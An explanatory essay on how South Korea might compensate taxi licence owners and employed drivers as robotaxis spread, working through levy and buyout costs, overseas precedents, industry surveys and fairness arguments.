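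The Bank also suggests letting taxi workers buy shares in Korean robotaxi companies at a low price. The shares would pay out only once the companies made a profit, which could take a long time. Individual taxi drivers in Seoul are 64.6 years old on average, and those who need money to retire on would probably prefer cash. The shares would also be worth little if foreign companies such as Pony.ai won the market.

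### A levy to raise 16 trillion won

Buying 160,000 licences at 100 million won each would cost 16 trillion won, or about $11 billion. Covering that cost at 800 won a trip would take 20 billion trips.

If each of Korea's 250,000 taxis provides 4,000 rides a year, about as many as a full-time American ride-hail driver, together they provide a billion. If robotaxis take over some of these rides and the total stays the same, the levy per ride needed to raise 16 trillion won depends on how many rides are charged and for how long.

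| Rides that pay the levy | Levy per ride over 10 years | Levy per ride over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16,000 won | 8,000 won |
| 50% | 3,200 won | 1,600 won |
| All | 1,600 won | 800 won |

Seoul's automated taxis have a base fare of 4,800 won, so hardly anyone would ride in one if a levy added 16,000 won. A levy on every taxi ride is more realistic, but then passengers in ordinary taxis would help pay for the buyout, and the remaining drivers would lose some customers to higher fares. The fund would also have to pay most owners before it collected the money. If it borrowed 16 trillion won at 3% and repaid the loan over 20 years, the levy on every ride would rise from 800 won to about 1,075.

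Buying licences only as robotaxis take over the work would be cheaper. When robotaxis provided a tenth of the rides, the fund would buy a tenth of the individual licences for 1.6 trillion won. A levy of 1,600 won on robotaxi rides alone would cover that in ten years. The levy would still be a third of the base fare, but a company that pays no drivers might be able to afford it.

If the government buys licences gradually, an owner may do better to let others sell first, because each cancelled licence leaves more fares for the remaining taxis, at least until robotaxis take them. But if owners come to fear that the money will run out, they will all want to sell at once. The government could avoid some of this by fixing the price in advance and promising to honour it for a set number of years.

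The sums available are small for now. Seoul's automated taxis provided 6,176 rides between April, when the city began charging for them, and mid-August. At 800 won each, those rides would have raised less than 5 million won, about a twentieth of the price of one licence. At the full monthly rate, Pony.ai's 200 cars would raise enough to buy fewer than ten licences a year.

### What New South Wales and Massachusetts paid

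Atkinson and Kim mention two places that have already charged for rides to help the taxi industry. Both did so in response to Uber and similar apps, and they paid very different amounts.

New South Wales, the Australian state that includes Sydney, legalised ride-hailing apps in December 2015. In 2018 it began charging a levy of 1 Australian dollar (A$1) on each taxi or app trip. Its first compensation package gave owners A$20,000 per taxi licence, for up to two licences, and set aside extra money for hardship. Sydney licences had sold for more than A$400,000 a few years earlier. In 2022 the state promised another A$150,000 for each Sydney licence, and it later raised the levy to A$1.20.

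Massachusetts introduced a charge of 20 cents on each app ride in 2016 and set aside 5 cents of it to help taxi and livery businesses modernise. With 81 million rides in 2018, the 5-cent share raised about $4 million. Boston alone has 1,825 taxi medallions, some of which had sold for around $700,000. If all the money had gone to the owners of Boston's medallions, they would have received about $2,200 per medallion that year.

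| | Recipients | Amount per licence | Compared with the peak price |
|---|---|---|---|
| New South Wales | Licence owners | A$170,000 in Sydney, in two stages | About 43% of A$400,000 |
| Massachusetts | Taxi and livery businesses | At most about $2,200 in 2018, if Boston had received everything | About 0.3% of $700,000 |
| Korean local buybacks | Owners who give up a licence | 95 to 110 million won | Close to today's Seoul price, but for few owners |

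The Massachusetts money could help a taxi company buy a booking system, but it was far too little to make up for the fall in medallion prices. New South Wales compensated owners much better, though many still lost more than half of what they had paid. The larger payment, promised in 2022, came about seven years after the state allowed the apps, too late for an owner whose loan fell due in 2018. Drivers who rented a taxi by the shift had no licence, so they received none of the payments made per licence.

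ITIF's proposal for Korea could run into the same delay. Atkinson and Kim want to open the market to any company that meets rules on safety, insurance and operations, and to use a larger levy to pay owners who choose to retire their licences. They argue, plausibly, that the fund is small because the rules keep out the companies that would pay into it. But buyers would lower their offers for licences as soon as the government announced open entry, well before the levy had raised much. Owners would be safer if the state borrowed the money first and used the levy to repay it.

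### Taxi companies and their drivers

Taxi companies would rather keep their licences and use them for robotaxis. At a forum in Seoul on 2 December 2026, Lee Yang-deok of the national federation of taxi companies said that technology firms and platforms should work with taxi companies instead of pushing them out. 정 (2026) reports in *택시업계 "자율주행 택시도 기존 면허 기반으로" 공론화* that Lee would keep the cap but consider allowing extra licences for operators that met technical requirements.

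Requiring robotaxi companies to buy a licence for each car would compensate owners without a public fund. At 100 million won a licence and 18 rides a day, the cost spread over ten years would be about 1,500 won a ride, close to the levy in the example of gradual buying. But each car would provide about 6,600 rides a year, the same number as 1.6 ordinary taxis, so some owners would lose trade without getting an offer for their licence. Kim Nam-gyun, a transport ministry official at the forum, warned that this approach could also be expensive for technology firms and make it hard for new companies to enter the market.

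At the forum, Hwang Soon-cheon of the University of Seoul presented a survey from May and June 2026 that shows why companies and drivers disagree. Of 75 taxi companies, 77% viewed robotaxis favourably, hoping they would solve problems such as labour costs and recruitment. Of 312 drivers, 54% opposed robotaxis, and 72% saw a serious threat to jobs.

At least 18% of the drivers therefore saw a threat but did not oppose robotaxis. Some may think opposition is useless. In *Bus, taxi workers feel vulnerable over self-driving future* (Jung, 2026), an official of the National Taxi Labor Union Federation said, "We know we cannot stop it simply by opposing it." Even if the 312 drivers were a random sample, the true share opposed could be anywhere from about 48% to 59%, so it is not certain that most drivers oppose robotaxis. The survey was about company taxis, so we can infer little from it about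 the 160,000 individual owners. Nobody represented these owners at the forum either, and Kim Nam-gyun said they should take part in future discussions.

Under the companies' plan, a taxi licence that now earns money only when someone drives the taxi could do so without a driver. The company would keep the licence and save a wage, while the driver would lose the job. A buyout would not help that driver much, because a fund that pays by the licence would pay the company. A company that sold 100 licences at 100 million won each would receive 10 billion won, and its drivers would receive nothing from the fund. They would normally get statutory severance pay from the company, about a month's wages for each year of service, but they are due that whenever they leave.

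Two 60-year-old drivers might each earn 2.5 million won a month, one with a licence bought for 100 million won and the other as a company employee. If the fund bought the licence for 100 million won, the owner would recover the purchase price. Both drivers would still need another job, and the fund would have paid neither of them for losing their current one. A buyout is therefore fair compensation for the licence, but not for the lost work.

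A fund could pay licence owners less and give the savings to employed drivers. Paying 80 million won instead of 100 million for each of the 160,000 individual licences would save 3.2 trillion won. If each of the roughly 90,000 company taxis has one driver, that would provide about 35 million won per driver, or 14 months' earnings in this example. Owners would object, and few would sell voluntarily for 80 million won while other buyers were paying more. But the levy can already fund better working conditions, so employed drivers have some basis in current policy for asking for a share.

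Unions are asking for a say in the decisions as well as protection for drivers' livelihoods. The government announced in August 2026 that it would draw up a profit-sharing model with transport companies, unions and automated-driving firms (이데일리's *국산 자율주행 AI 상용화 속도…광주 넘어 실증지역 확대* (2026)). The unions' involvement gives employed drivers a place in the talks. How much they gain will depend on whether profits go to former drivers or to licence holders.

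### The driver-shortage argument

Seoul has 16 automated buses and wants 500 by 2030, about 6.8% of its fleet. Lee Su-jin, who directs the city's future mobility division, told Jung that the buses would start on routes without enough drivers, including some early-morning services. She also said that safety operators would remain necessary as the technology develops.

This is a fairly good argument for buses. If a route has no driver, an automated bus takes nobody's job and gives passengers a service they lacked. The need may be greater outside Seoul. An official in Gangneung, on the east coast, said that bus companies lose money on remote routes and have serious trouble recruiting drivers for them (정, 2026, *'세계 교통 올림픽'에 전세계 6만명 몰린다...ITS 세계총회 준비 현장가보니*).

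Even all 500 buses might not force Seoul to dismiss anyone. If keeping one bus running all week takes two and a half drivers, the fleet needs about 18,400 drivers, and 500 driverless buses would do the work of 1,250 of them. If one driver in 32 retires each year, about 2,300 would leave over four years, which is more than the buses would replace. But a bus bought for the 4 am service can also run at noon, when drivers are available, so the city would have to stick to its principle after the first few routes. A Seoul bus union official told Jung that the technology should only assist drivers, who also answer passengers' questions and prevent injuries at the doors.

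Korea has too many taxis but a shortage of taxi drivers. SPRI's *도시여객운송 시장의 현황과 과제* (2019) put the supply of taxis in Korea's main cities at three times that of major cities abroad. Fares were low, yet passengers struggled to get a taxi at peak times. With so many taxis competing for low fares, a company driver may not earn enough to stay in the job. Buying back licences could therefore ease the driver shortage by leaving more income for each remaining driver. It would also weaken the companies' case for robotaxis.

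For taxis, the shortage argument is probably strongest at night. Half of Seoul's individual taxi drivers are 65 or older, and many would presumably rather not work until 5 am. The city's automated taxis run from 10 pm to 5 am on weekdays, so they compete little with drivers who finish by 9 pm. Seoul plans to add daytime service later, and the argument for that will be much weaker. The city has promised to consult the taxi industry before adding more cars.

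The union federation's official told Jung that many drivers "think they can work a few more years and then retire" before robotaxis affect them. This is reassuring for an employed driver of 64, but it may falsely reassure an owner of the same age, who needs to sell the licence on retiring and will get less for it if buyers expect robotaxis soon.

### Should Korea pay?

The Bank of Korea estimates that 7,000 robotaxis in Seoul, about a tenth of the city's taxis, would be worth 160 billion won a year to passengers. At an interest rate of 5%, that gain is worth 3.2 trillion won today if it continues indefinitely. Seoul's 49,083 individual licences are worth about 5.2 trillion won at the 2024 price. If licences lost less than about 60% of their value, passengers could compensate the owners in full and still be better off. This calculation leaves out gains from safety and company profits, as well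 as employed drivers' lost wages.

The winners also have a practical reason to pay. If owners' opposition delayed robotaxis in Seoul by five years, passengers would lose about 800 billion won, enough to buy 8,000 licences at 100 million won each. The Bank's governor, Lee Changyong, argued in October 2025 that delay could leave drivers worse off too when robotaxis arrive (The Asia Business Daily's *In Structural Reform, It Is Important to Start Implementing Even Small Ideas* (2025)). He is probably right about the people who will be driving then, but an owner who sells during the delay passes the loss to the buyer, so many of today's owners have good reason to prefer delay.

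Owners also relied on the state, which limited the number of licences and let people trade them. In 2020 parliament stopped a popular competitor, so someone who bought a licence for 100 million won in 2021 could reasonably have concluded that the government would go on protecting its value. The state helped create that expectation and should bear at least part of the cost of ending it, although opponents of compensation can fairly reply that nobody promised to keep taxis scarce forever and that the scarcity has meant long waits for passengers.

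The reliance argument is weaker for recent buyers. In November 2025 the government announced a plan to commercialise Level 4 vehicles by 2027 (Financial News, *Full-scale Launch of 'Level 4' Self-Driving in 2027*, 2025), so anyone who buys a licence now has been warned. The argument also gives little support to paying every owner the same price. If that price were 100 million won, an owner who paid 60 million would gain 40 million, while one who paid 106 million would lose 6 million. Refunding what each owner paid would fit the argument better, but the market price is easier to check, and long-standing owners may have been counting on that price as a pension.

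Opponents can also argue that other displaced workers get nothing. Thousands of Tada drivers in Korea lost their work in 2020, and no fund compensated them. Parliament had protected the value of taxi licences partly at their expense. It would be hard to explain to those drivers why a taxi owner deserves 100 million won for losing to a competitor.

The licence partly justifies treating taxi drivers who own one differently from Tada's drivers, who had not paid 100 million won for permission to work. But it gives no reason to treat an employed taxi driver, who owns no licence, better than a bank teller whose job disappears. If both have the same earnings and prospects, the teller could fairly ask why only the driver gets retraining money. Korea could pay for the licences from the levy and help both workers through the same public programme, which should have been open to Tada's drivers as well.
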